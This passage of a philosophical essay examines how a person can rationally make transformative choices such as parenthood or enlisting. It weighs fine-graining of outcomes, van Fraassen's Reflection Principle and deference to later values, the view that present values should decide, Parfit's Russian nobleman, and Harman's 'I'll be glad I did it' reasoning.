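Fine-graining requires the woman to list how good parenthood might be, but she may suspect that it would bring fears, pleasures or obligations she has no concept of yet. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson treat a transformative choice as one in which the chooser expects her *awareness* to grow. Unlike someone who is merely uncertain which of several possible outcomes will occur, she also thinks that her list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

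A chooser who knows her list of outcomes is incomplete can add an entry for whatever is missing. Suppose the woman is 50% confident that parenthood would go well in a way she can describe, which she values at 10, and 30% confident that it would go badly in a way she can describe, which she values at −5. She assigns the remaining 20% to outcomes she cannot describe. If she values this remainder at 2, the expected utility of parenthood is 5 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.9, and she should become a parent. If she values it at −3, the total is 2.9, and staying childless is slightly better.

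She may choose a number for the remainder, but coherence limits her choice. Her credences must add up to 1, so the more probability she gives to surprises, the less she can give to the outcomes she already has in mind. The value she gives the remainder now must also equal the value she expects, on average, to give its contents once she can describe them. If she expects the surprises of parenthood to be worth −3 to her on average, she cannot coherently value them at 2 today. This requirement is related to van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, and it is reasonable as long as she will only have learned more by then. If parenthood also changes what she cares about, it is less clear why her present valuation should match the later one.

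Coherence does not determine which number she should use. One woman might expect good surprises and another bad ones, and they could make opposite choices while both being coherent. They need some evidence about experiences they cannot describe. Villiger's earlier paper *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) argues that a person always knows at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities, because some facts hold for experiences of every kind. This helps, but a woman whose options are as close as 3.9 and 3 also needs to know roughly where in that range her own experience is likely to fall.

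### Relying on one's own record

Sometimes a person can decide without estimating the unknown value, because her other reasons are strong enough. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, describe a woman deciding whether to have a child who gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what being a parent would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, so that criterion counts wholly in favour. Money counts equally for and against. Having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before she considers what it would be like. Not having one scores 0.175, or 0.425 if the unknown criterion counts wholly against having a child, so she can rationally have the child without knowing what it would be like.

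Reuter and Messerli's surveys suggest that many people do give what an experience is like only a minor role in such decisions. But the calculation works because the woman has limited the unknown value in advance to a quarter of the total. Paul denies that the woman can set this limit, because the unknown value might, in Paul's view, outweigh everything else.

Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, tries to control this risk by having a person consult her own past. Suppose she has made several transformative choices because she wanted the outcomes, and living through those outcomes turned out to be good for her. Suppose also that other people's testimony suggests the pattern will hold this time. Villiger argues that if she wants the new outcome, she can infer that the expected value of living through it is positive, even if she doesn't know how large it is. She may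 then choose the new outcome if its other, known value is at least as high as the *total* value of each alternative.

She might, for example, want to emigrate. She values the move at 5 for its effects on her work and family, leaving aside what life abroad would be like, and she values staying at 4 in total. If the unknown part is positive on average, emigrating is worth more than 5, and she should go. If the known value of moving were only 3, she could not decide by Villiger's rule alone, because she would need to know whether the unknown part was worth more than 1.

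The proposal is modest and resembles what sensible people already seem to do, but few people make enough transformative choices to have much of a record. Someone who enjoyed university and a first job abroad may learn little from that about how she would value parenthood. In a later paper, Villiger raises a similar doubt about whether an AI system could use someone's past behaviour to predict how she will value a transformative outcome. He argues that no past decision is roughly equivalent to a transformative one, because otherwise the new decision would not be transformative. A defender could reply that the record shows how reliable a person's desires are, regardless of what she desires.

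Her record may also be biased towards success. If each of those earlier choices changed her values, she now judges them by values they helped produce, and that may be the only reason she counts every one as a success.

### A forecast of later values

Suppose someone overcame these difficulties and could tell a woman exactly how she would rate parenthood once she was a parent. Villiger argues that her decision would still be open, because a prediction would not determine how much weight to give her present and future preferences. Dougherty and colleagues also treat changing preferences as a separate problem, which standard decision theory leaves unsolved. Pettigrew sets aside the possibility of changing utilities when he introduces fine-graining, and takes it up elsewhere in his book.

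Fine-graining can make the problem easy to miss. When the woman considers a state in which parenthood is "worth 10 to her", she might mean that it would satisfy her present values, though she can't yet tell. In that case she is like someone who would love durian but has never tasted it, and she should use the 10. But parenthood might be worth −2 by her present values and 10 only by the values she would acquire as a parent. If she uses 10 in the formula in that case, she has already decided to count her later values instead of her present ones. She cannot settle that choice by relying on parents' testimony, however accurate, because parents report only how they rate parenthood after it has changed them.

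The vampires' friend has much the same evidence as Mary outside the Mystery Closet. Everyone who has tried either experience recommends it, and nobody can explain what it is like. But Mary can reasonably assume that the customers care about the same things when they come out as when they went in, whereas becoming a vampire changes what people care about. So the friend can be almost certain that she would be glad she was bitten without knowing whether that is a reason to accept the bite.

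## The view that later values deserve deference

The vampires' friend would have a good reason to accept the bite if a vampire's life really were better than hers and vampires were in a position to know it. Their enthusiasm would then be better-informed testimony, as would her own after the bite. This is the strongest case for deferring to later values, and it assumes that values are judgments that can be right or wrong about which life is better.

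People whose values have changed often describe the change as a discovery, as when new parents say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. An *objectivist about value*, as Pettigrew uses the term, takes such remarks literally and holds that a person's values express her beliefs about what is really valuable. In one of his examples, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now wants only to study particle physics. An objectivist would say that she used to be confident that a life in music was more valuable and is now confident that a life in physics is.

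More precisely, the objectivist assumes that one true utility function gives every outcome its real worth, and that people are unsure which function it is. A person's own utility for an outcome is then the worth she expects it to have:

her utility for an outcome = sum over the candidate functions of [her credence that the function is the true one × the worth it gives the outcome]

This is close to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, on which a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she expects it to be good. Many philosophers think that David Lewis proved it inconsistent with standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that his proof relied on a condition that is inconsistent with the version of decision theory he assumed. The reply removes a quick way of dismissing objectivism, though it doesn't show that objectivism is true.

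If values are beliefs, a woman deciding whether to adopt has to work out whether her present self or her later self is more likely to be right about the value of parenthood, rather than choose between two rival standards. Her later self would have experience of being a parent, which her present self lacks.

### The Reflection Principle

People rarely struggle to decide whether to plan a picnic by today's opinion about the weather or by tomorrow's. If a woman knew that reading the forecast tomorrow would leave her 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she would become 70% confident now. If she thought it equally likely that she would end up 60% or 70% confident, she would be 65% confident now.

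Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle turns this habit into a rule. A person's present credence in any claim should be the average of the credences she might have at some later time, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

credence now in A = sum over her possible later selves of [credence now that she will be this self × this self's credence in A]

Van Fraassen first stated the rule in 1984 in a slightly stronger form, which has the same shape as Elga's rule for deferring to a weather forecaster:

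credence now in A, given that her later credence in A will be *r*, equals *r*

His original argument was about betting. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that by tomorrow she will be 80% confident of rain, but she also thinks that even if she becomes that confident, rain will be only 50% likely. Today she will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, with the sale cancelled if her confidence does not rise to 80%. If it does rise, she will buy the ticket back tomorrow for 80 cents, a price that will then seem fair to her, and so lose 30 cents whether or not it rains. A bookmaker can make her lose in every case by adding an even bet of 15 cents, which she wins if her confidence rises and loses if it does not. She then ends up 15 cents poorer either way, although each bet seemed fair to her when she made it.

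### Effie and the army

An objectivist can apply the Reflection Principle to credences about value. Pettigrew proves that a person who does so no longer has to choose between her present and later values, given one further assumption, which he calls the Independence Principle. It holds that learning what is really valuable gives her no evidence about what will happen if she takes an option, and vice versa. For instance, learning that soldiering is a fine life would give a woman no evidence about whether the army will accept her.

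The theorem says that if she satisfies both principles, then:

value now of an option = sum over her possible later selves of [credence now that she will be this self if she takes the option × the value this self gives the option]

The proof starts from the objectivist view that an option's present value is the average real worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by credences about what will happen and about what is valuable. By Reflection, each of those credences is an average of later credences. Substituting these averages and grouping the terms by later self gives the right-hand side of the equation. Independence, which her later selves must also respect, lets her multiply the two kinds of credence together.

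Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is 20 and doesn't much mind whether she becomes a soldier. She has noticed that people develop strong feelings about army life during their twenties, and she thinks she is equally likely to end up admiring it or despising it, whether or not she enlists. Suppose soldiering is really worth either 9 or 1, and civilian life is worth 5 either way. Effie has a credence of 0.5 in each value for soldiering, so today she values enlisting at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, the same as civilian life.

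By the age of 30 Effie will have moved to a credence of 0.9 in one of the two values. If she has come to admire the army, she will value enlisting at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she has come to despise it, she will value enlisting at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Today she expects an average of 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is her present valuation, so she gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or her expected later ones.

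This harmony depends on the stipulation that enlisting would not affect how her values develop. Suppose instead that it would make her 90% likely to become someone who admires the army. On the supposition that she enlists, Reflection now requires her credence that soldiering is worth 9 to be

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the value of enlisting becomes 0.82 × 9 + 0.18 × 1 = 7.56. Civilian life is still worth 5, so she should sign up, although she began by thinking that soldiering was just as likely to be worth 1 as 9.

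Enlisting does not affect whether soldiering is a better life, so Effie can raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.82 only if the way recruits change is evidence about what soldiering is worth. It might be, since recruits see a good deal that civilians do not, and this may be what convinces them. But in that case Effie already has the evidence, and her credence should be 0.82 whether she supposes that she enlists or that she stays at home. If staying at home would leave her equally likely to admire or despise the army, however, Reflection requires a credence of 0.5 on that supposition. Reflection would therefore give her different credences on the two suppositions about a fact that her choice does not affect, so she cannot treat both possible later selves as experts.

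The calculation also gives the same result whether the army educates its recruits or merely persuades them. If the training became effective enough to make every recruit admire the army, Reflection would raise the value of enlisting to 8.2.

### Later opinions that are worse

Some later opinions deserve no deference. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man has just eaten psilocybin mushrooms. He knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. If he followed Reflection, he would become very confident of it now, which would be absurd.

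Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) retells William Talbott's example of someone eating spaghetti who knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. Since she has spaghetti one night in ten, she will later be 10% confident that she had it tonight, but she should not lower her confidence to 10% while she is eating it. Critics mostly used cases that resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them by restating the principle and defending it without the betting argument. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers still find the principle implausible as a general rule.

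Fernando's pension is an example of the problem for values. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and opting in is irreversible. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. On an objectivist view, Fernando is now confident that giving to charity is more valuable, and he knows he will become confident of the opposite. Under Reflection, he should change his mind today and opt out.

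Pettigrew thinks the natural reaction is that Fernando should opt in, because his credences will shift for no good reason to ones that his evidence does not support. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker rule, the *Weak Reflection Principle*. It has the same formula as Reflection, but it applies only if the person knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will have reached them from her present ones by a rational process. It doesn't apply to the man who ate the mushrooms, and Pettigrew thinks it doesn't apply to Fernando either.

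The two cases are less alike than this suggests. Everyone, including the man once sober, can agree that psilocybin is a poor guide to whether he has left the Earth. The retired Fernando will probably not think age has clouded his judgement, and he may say he has finally understood what he owes his children. Pettigrew's verdict is correct if Fernando learns nothing between now and retirement, but a real person in Fernando's position would have to establish that, with only his present views of charity and family to judge by.

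### Later opinions that are merely different

Pettigrew designed his next case to defeat the Weak Reflection Principle as well. Franklin, Fernando's partner, can give 10% of his pension to health charities, give it to educational charities, or keep it all. He prefers health to education, and either of them to keeping the money. He has watched his relatives' priorities shift as they aged, so he expects to put education first by the time he retires. He thinks both rankings and the shift between them are reasonable. The Weak Reflection Principle therefore requires him to put education first today. But it is hard to see what mistake he makes if he supports a health charity while he still cares more about health.

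Pettigrew makes the same point without mentioning values. Suppose a person's evidence allows any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash next month. She starts at 0.45 and drifts up to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. Every credence she holds along the way is rational. If she knew in advance that this would happen, Weak Reflection would require her to start at 0.46. But she will be no better informed then, so she has no reason to adopt the later credence now.

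Both examples assume *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. Opponents defend *uniqueness*, the view that it supports only one. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, argue that the usual motivations for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or assume what they are meant to prove. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, replies that four of the five counterexamples Titelbaum and Kopec had collected fail, and that a small change to uniqueness accommodates the fifth. If uniqueness is true, at least one of Franklin's two rankings must be a mistake about value, and his case no longer counts against Weak Reflection.

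*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) resists the idea of a neutral change, and does so without relying on uniqueness. Spohn thinks nobody who is firmly convinced today that they will be healthy next year could be indifferent to the prospect of waking tomorrow, with no new information, just as firmly convinced of the opposite. The change would seem arbitrary, so they should reject it and keep their present view. He attributes this to beliefs being judged by a single standard, truth. But he adds that many standards apply to what sort of person to be, and that people often have no definite preference between the ways they might change.

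Franklin therefore has no reason to defer to his older self, whether his shift is a change of belief or a change in the sort of person he is. An objectivist must say it is a change of belief. On Spohn's view, Franklin then cannot regard it as neutral, and he should treat it as a change for the worse unless he expects to acquire some reason for it. If the shift is instead a change in the sort of person he is, he may regard it as neutral, but his older self knows no more about charities than he does.

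### Ten people in a room

A later opinion that is rational but no better informed can still be evidence. *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, by Titelbaum and Kopec, describes a case called the Reasoning Room, in which ten people share the same evidence but reason about it by different methods. Whenever they consider a claim, nine of them reach one conclusion, which is always right, and the tenth reaches the opposite one. Nobody can predict who will dissent, but in the long run each person dissents, and is therefore wrong, 10% of the time.

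Suppose that a woman in the room concludes that some claim is true. Her method works 90% of the time, so her credence is 0.9. She then asks one of the other nine, picked at random, and he is only 10% confident of the claim. She may be in the majority and have picked the one dissenter among the other nine, which had a probability of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Or she may be the dissenter herself, which also had a probability of 0.1, since everyone she could have asked would then disagree with her. The two explanations are equally likely, so her credence should fall to 0.5. If he had agreed with her, she would have known that they were both in the majority, and her credence should have risen to 1.

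Pettigrew suggests imagining that the other nine people are the woman's own future selves. The original Reflection principle requires her to adopt whichever credence she hears, 0.9 or 0.1, but she should move to 1 or 0.5 respectively. The averaged form also gives the wrong credence. Before she asks anyone, she has a 0.8 chance of hearing 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of hearing 0.1, so her credence under Reflection would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, when it should be 0.9.

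Probability theory requires only that her present credence equal the average of the credences she would have *after learning* what her later self thinks, and it does, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Reflection adds the assumption that she should adopt her later self's opinion once she learns it. Without that assumption, she has to judge how reliable the opinion is. Pettigrew concludes that an objectivist should act on her present credences, after adjusting them for whatever her expected later credences indicate. Franklin might support education, or health, or something in between, depending on how much he thinks older people's priorities reveal about the worth of charities.

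### When probability theory requires deference

Briggs identifies conditions under which copying one's later credence is exactly right. The person must be certain that she will learn only truths and that she will revise her credences by *conditionalisation*, which means that after learning some evidence, her new credence in a claim will be the credence she already has in that claim given that evidence. Briggs also assumes, among other idealisations, that the person knows her own present credences and will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. Reflection then follows from the axioms of probability.

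The forecast example shows why. Suppose that tomorrow's paper will carry one of several forecasts, and a woman now thinks that two of them would make rain 80% likely. If she is told only that she will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow, she can infer that she will have read one of those two. Since either would make rain 80% likely, rain is 80% likely given what she now knows. Her present credences already determine how likely rain is given each forecast, so she isn't taking her later self's word for anything.

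Few people can be certain that they will reason perfectly, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

credence now in A, given that her later credence in A will be *r*, equals *r* − *D*

where *D* is the amount by which she expects *r* to exceed what her later evidence will support. Briggs applies this to Persi, a magician who may or may not know how a fair coin landed. Someone who is 90% sure that he knows should be 95% confident of heads if he reports heads, because even if he is guessing, he has an even chance of being right. But Persi is so eloquent that she will end up certain. Here *D* is 0.05, and she should defer to her later self almost completely. In David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, *D* cancels the whole effect of the drug, and her present credence stays where it was.

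This formula would let Effie defer in part. Suppose she expects that drill and comradeship will inflate an admiring soldier's confidence by 0.3. Given that she will become 90% confident that soldiering is worth 9, she should now be 60% confident of it, which makes the expected value of soldiering 5.8 instead of 8.2. But to estimate the 0.3, she needs some idea of what a soldier's experience really supports before she has had that experience.

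Briggs's most instructive case involves a change in standards of evidence. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at an imaginary William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She expects studying there to leave her 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks the place would ruin her judgement, she should ignore that prediction. If she thinks it would make her sensitive to evidence she now overlooks, and that she would respond to this evidence correctly, she should already be 90% confident, given that she will end up with that confidence. If she expects some of both, she should move part of the way towards 90%. The prediction that she will become a believer is the same in all three cases. A prospective parent who expects to care less about her career is in a similar position, since the prediction doesn't show whether parenthood would improve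 her judgement or impair it.

Briggs also explains why the betting argument fails. A bookmaker can take money from anyone who expects her later judgement to go wrong. But the loss comes from *self-doubt*, a suspicion that her credences are or will be faulty, and does not show that her present credences are inconsistent. A woman about to take the flying drug would be better off losing the bet than believing she can fly.

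Reflection remains useful as a test of whether a change in credence can be modelled as learning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones can be modelled as conditionalisation if and only if a general form of Reflection links them. If Effie is 90% likely to become an admirer of the army by enlisting, but her present credence is 0.5, she cannot model that change as learning. If she expected only to follow the evidence, she would have to think it as likely to turn her against the army as in favour of it.

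A change can also pass the test even if it involves no learning. The original Effie's later credences average 0.5, as Reflection requires, but they would still average 0.5 if something as arbitrary as a coin toss determined how people come to feel about the army in their twenties. If Effie believed that, hearing that she would become an admirer should leave her credence at 0.5.

### Regret and new information

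These results concern credences, so they apply to values only if the objectivist is right that values are a kind of belief. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes applying Reflection to desires directly. His principle, *Desire Reflection*, says that the present desirability of an option should equal its expected later desirability, so that a person who follows it cannot foresee regretting her decision.

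Arntzenius imagines a customer who gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside his door. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to switch back. The merchant would make 20 cents, and the customer would get the juice he was going to get anyway. The customer could see this coming and refuse the first switch, but Arntzenius finds something deeply worrying about such a foreseeable reversal.

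The principle allows tastes to change. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But the principle forbids her to want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Fernando violates it because his present and later selves disagree about the same 10% of his pension.

Arntzenius does not need Desire Reflection in full. He defends a weaker version, which rules out foreseeable reversals of desire that result merely from conditionalising on evidence. He argues by analogy with a friend who began with the same beliefs and utilities as the chooser and has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to share the new information but can give advice. The chooser should surely take that advice, and for the same reason she should listen to a future self who differs from her only in having learned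 more.

Even this version goes too far, as Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Desire Reflection* (2008) shows with a lottery example. Mary can pay $1 for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Through an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning if she doesn't buy one. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later she learns whether she won, but by then she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. If she won, she will hope she didn't buy one, because then she is $1,000 richer rather than $999. If she lost, she will also hope she didn't, because then she has saved a dollar. Mary can be certain in advance that she will hope she didn't buy the ticket, but she is still right to buy it.

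Averaging fails here because the later self knows something that depends on the choice. If Mary is confident that she will buy a ticket, she thinks she has about an even chance of winning, so she expects that she will later give not having bought one an average desirability of about $500. But not buying is worth only about 10 cents to her now, since without a ticket she would almost certainly win nothing. Schwarz points out that a conditional rule still holds, on which the desirability of an option, given that its later desirability will be *x*, is *x*. If Mary doesn't buy a ticket and later finds that not buying is worth $1,000, she has won without a ticket, and that outcome is worth $1,000 to her now.

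In a later post, *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz distinguishes which option Mary should choose from which option she would be glad to hear she had taken. The lottery refutes a rule about which news to welcome, but he still finds it highly plausible that if a person would judge one option more worth choosing than another whatever the answer to some question, she should make that judgment before she knows the answer.

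That rule compares what a person should choose on different information, holding her basic desires fixed. Arntzenius's friend likewise has the chooser's own utilities. Suppose instead that he had learned more about the army and had also developed a taste for danger. If he advised Effie to enlist, she couldn't tell whether his advice came from what he had learned or from his new taste. In Pettigrew's simplified adoption case, the woman's present values make adopting worth 4 and not adopting worth 7. She already knows every relevant fact about what would happen, so no further such information would make adopting the better choice by those values. As a parent she would value adopting at 9, but only because her values would have changed, so a rule about new information doesn't apply.

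Pettigrew distinguishes disagreement about facts from disagreement about wants by imagining one person who decides for a group. If everyone in the group wants the same things but disagrees about the facts, she can collect their opinions, revise her own and act on the result. The others might think she weighed the evidence badly, but she has not treated them unfairly. If they want different things and she acts on her own wants, they can complain of unfairness, however carefully she listened. The same is true of a person's past and future selves, unless they are all trying to get the same thing right.

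Objectivists think that a person's earlier and later selves all want what is really valuable and differ only in their beliefs about what that is. If so, the change in the adoptive mother is new information after all, and she can defer to it to the extent that she expects to have learned it properly.

### What deference requires

Deference therefore makes sense only if there is something a woman's present and later selves can be right or wrong about. Pettigrew accepts that there are some facts about value. Nearly everyone agrees that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on his little finger. But the theorem about Effie requires a single true utility function, which would also determine whether conformity is better than self-direction and physics better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew finds it implausible that such a function exists, so he rejects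 the objectivist solution.

His objection is convincing against the complete theory, but a person can defer on a particular question without accepting the whole theory. Someone who has never taken animal suffering seriously, and expects to do so after working on a farm, may well think that there is a fact about whether it matters and that he will be better able to recognize it then. Many people find it much harder to believe that there is a fact about whether the childless woman should put her friends before a possible child. If there isn't one, a parent who puts the child first has not discovered anything by doing so.

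Where there is such a fact, the person must also expect her later self to be closer to it. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. They show that this amounts to always expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate. This standard is more forgiving than Reflection, which they point out breaks down when the expert is less than certain that she deserves deference. A thoughtful parent may well wonder whether love for her child has biased her, but she could still be a better judge than her earlier self.

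To defer to her later values, a person must expect, before she changes, that they will be more accurate. Spohn likewise leaves it to each person to judge which changes in her opinions are improvements. She can do this if she has evidence about how the change works, for instance that it exposes people to things they had overlooked and leaves their judgement on other matters intact. Whether people who have changed know more is partly an empirical question. The vampires' friend has only their word that the bite improved their understanding, and a prediction that she will say the same. Later approval is weak evidence when the change would produce it whether or not the new life was good.

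A person can also defer on some questions and not others. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using the Weather Service's probabilities for decisions that depend on the weather and one's own for everything else. A childless woman could similarly accept parents' estimates of how bad the sleepless nights are, or how absorbing a small child can be, because they have lived through both. But she also has to weigh these things against her work and her friends. Parents are experts on only one side of that comparison, and parenthood may have changed how they make it.

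## The view that present values should decide

A woman who cannot tell whether parenthood would improve her judgement or merely change it could decide by the values she holds today. Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, call this the *ex ante privilege* view. On this view, she can still consider her later values. She can ask whether she would like to have them and, if so, take them on now. She can also treat them as facts about how her life would go. In the simplified adoption case, the 4 that the woman gives to adopting by her present values may already reflect how much she cares today about being happy in ten years. But if she has considered all this and still prefers not to adopt, the 9 she would give as a parent is no further reason to do so.

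The simplest argument for the view is that a person can only act on what moves her. The love a childless woman would feel for her child if she had one cannot move her now. On the desire theory of reasons, which philosophers trace to David Hume, it is rational to pursue something because one wants it now. The view also fits standard decision theory, which uses the chooser's utilities at the time of the choice.

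MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, defends the desire theory and adds that values usually give a person a reason to keep them. Someone who wants to end hunger will do more about it if she keeps wanting to, so she has a reason to avoid a change that would leave her indifferent. But a man who wants to be attractive to women may find that this desire makes him unattractive. He should then try to lose it, though his reason for doing so still comes from the value he has now.

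### The Russian nobleman

A person may also resist a change because she thinks she would not survive it in the sense that matters to her. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

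In middle age the landowner does change his mind, and he tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. Normally the person who received a promise can do this, unless their judgement is clouded. For example, a smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes cannot cancel the promise by begging for one. The landowner's judgement is not clouded, but Parfit thinks that his wife may still see herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her.

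Parfit's account of personal identity allows for this thought. He holds that a person's survival consists in continuities of body and mind, including psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can vary in strength, so it can be natural to divide a life into successive selves, as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods.

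In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that the argument also works against the young socialist. Parfit holds that nobody can bind another self by a promise. If the landowner is a different self, the young socialist has tried to give away someone else's inheritance. Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole person, so he keeps some right to release her.

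The first objection is serious for anyone who wants to restrict what a future self can do. The more completely a change would replace the young man, the more reason he has to dread it, but the weaker his claim to decide what his successor may own. The objection matters less to a woman deciding whether to have a child, because if she declines, the parent she would have been never exists and so has nothing taken from her.

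The philosopher Rebecca Chan offers a way to describe such a loss without saying that anyone dies. *Transformed By Faith* (Chan 2019) distinguishes being the same person from having the same *practical identity*, by which she means a person's core preferences, life goals and ways of dealing with the world. A religious convert is still the same person but may have a new practical identity. The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* explains how she applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a non-believer should try to believe in God because infinite happiness outweighs any finite cost. Chan thinks self-interest follows practical identity. The infinite happiness would therefore go to a believer with a different practical identity, so the appeal to the non-believer's self-interest fails.

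It is hard to say how much has to change before this applies. The entry describes experiments by Molouki and colleagues (2020) in which people treated their moral traits and personality as most central to who they are, and saw changes as more drastic if they were negative or unwanted. The second finding is a problem for the argument from loss. If a woman feels that parenthood would replace her with someone else, and she feels this partly because she does not want to become a parent, then the feeling comes from her present values and gives her no independent reason to follow them.

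### Values about one's own values

Some people would welcome a change in what they care about. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything, including his conversations. He might enjoy joking with his friends, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is confident that spending more time with her would have that effect.

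Giang's wish is a *higher-order value*, a value about which values to have. On a variant of the present-values view, higher-order values should decide whether a person undergoes a change. Giang should then see more of Gail, although their evenings would be too frivolous by his ordinary values. The young Russian should likewise sign his document, because he wants to remain a socialist. Ullmann-Margalit's man who feared becoming boring should also stay childless.

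The variant is attractive because people do not endorse all their desires. Someone addicted to a drug may want it badly and wish that he did not. Several philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt, have argued that only some of a person's desires are truly his own. If so, a person's view of his own desires might seem the right guide to what he really cares about.

Pettigrew denies that higher-order values have any special authority. A wish about one's values is just another desire, and a person may have acquired it for bad reasons. If Giang wished to be more frivolous only because his colleagues teased him, his love of seriousness might be a better guide to what he cares about. Sebo and Paul note that a transformative experience can also change a person's higher-order preferences, as happened when the boring father came to approve of himself. Higher-order values can therefore help someone like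 Giang, whose present values conflict, but not someone whose earlier and later selves disagree about which values to have.

### Being glad afterwards

A woman who doubts that her present values are special may still decide by them if the case for her later values is poor. That case is often just a prediction that she will be glad of her choice. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with an evening when Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work.

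The same reasoning can go badly wrong. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier later and that having a baby now would damage her education. She should wait, even though she also knows that she would love the child and be glad she had not waited.

According to Harman, the young mother may love her child and still see clearly that things would have gone better if she had waited. Her love makes it reasonable for her to prefer that he exists anyway. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so that preference would not yet be reasonable.

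Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*: if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and does not expect to be in a worse position to judge then, she should have that preference now. A rule like van Fraassen's might still be correct for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same. Reasonable preferences do not always aim at what is best, because they depend partly on whom a person loves, which changes.

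The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love the child she had in her twenties. So the reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman also rejects the weaker claim that either choice is reasonable if the girl would be glad of it, because she thinks that conceiving at fourteen would be unreasonable. Comparing how glad each choice would make the girl doesn't settle the matter either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad of that child than of a prudent decision not to have it, because prudence rarely stirs such strong feelings.

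Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will probably love the deaf adult their child becomes, and will not wish that person different. Harman argues that this does not show they should decline. She also believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she admits is controversial. Her objection to Reflection for Desires depends only on the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer declining.

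Pettigrew disagrees with Harman's analysis of the disability rights literature, and he uses a case on which he hopes they can agree. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If she does not wait, she will probably come to value the child she has more than any other she might have had, including the healthy one. She would be glad either way, but she should obviously wait. Pettigrew thinks this is because she will value the result equally highly in both cases, so her present preference for a child without the illness breaks the tie.

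### When gladness is a good guide

Harman does not think people should stop reasoning from what they expect to be glad about. Working on her paper would make things go better, and that explains both why she would be glad she did it and why she should do it. Her expected gladness is therefore a sign that working is the right choice. She thinks this is typical, so people who expect to be glad have some reason to go ahead unless they know of something that defeats it. Their gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It might also come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person they would otherwise have been.

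The last of these possibilities applies to many choices. Harman describes someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Others would call him lazy, which doesn't bother him, and he likes his habit of challenging authority. Army life would make him tough and respectful, and he would come to value these traits. Harman thinks that his future gladness gives him no good reason to enlist. But transformative experiences all change people in this way, so much the same doubt arises about nearly all of them. On her account, future gladness is a poor guide to the choices that interest Paul, though it is a good guide to how to spend an evening.

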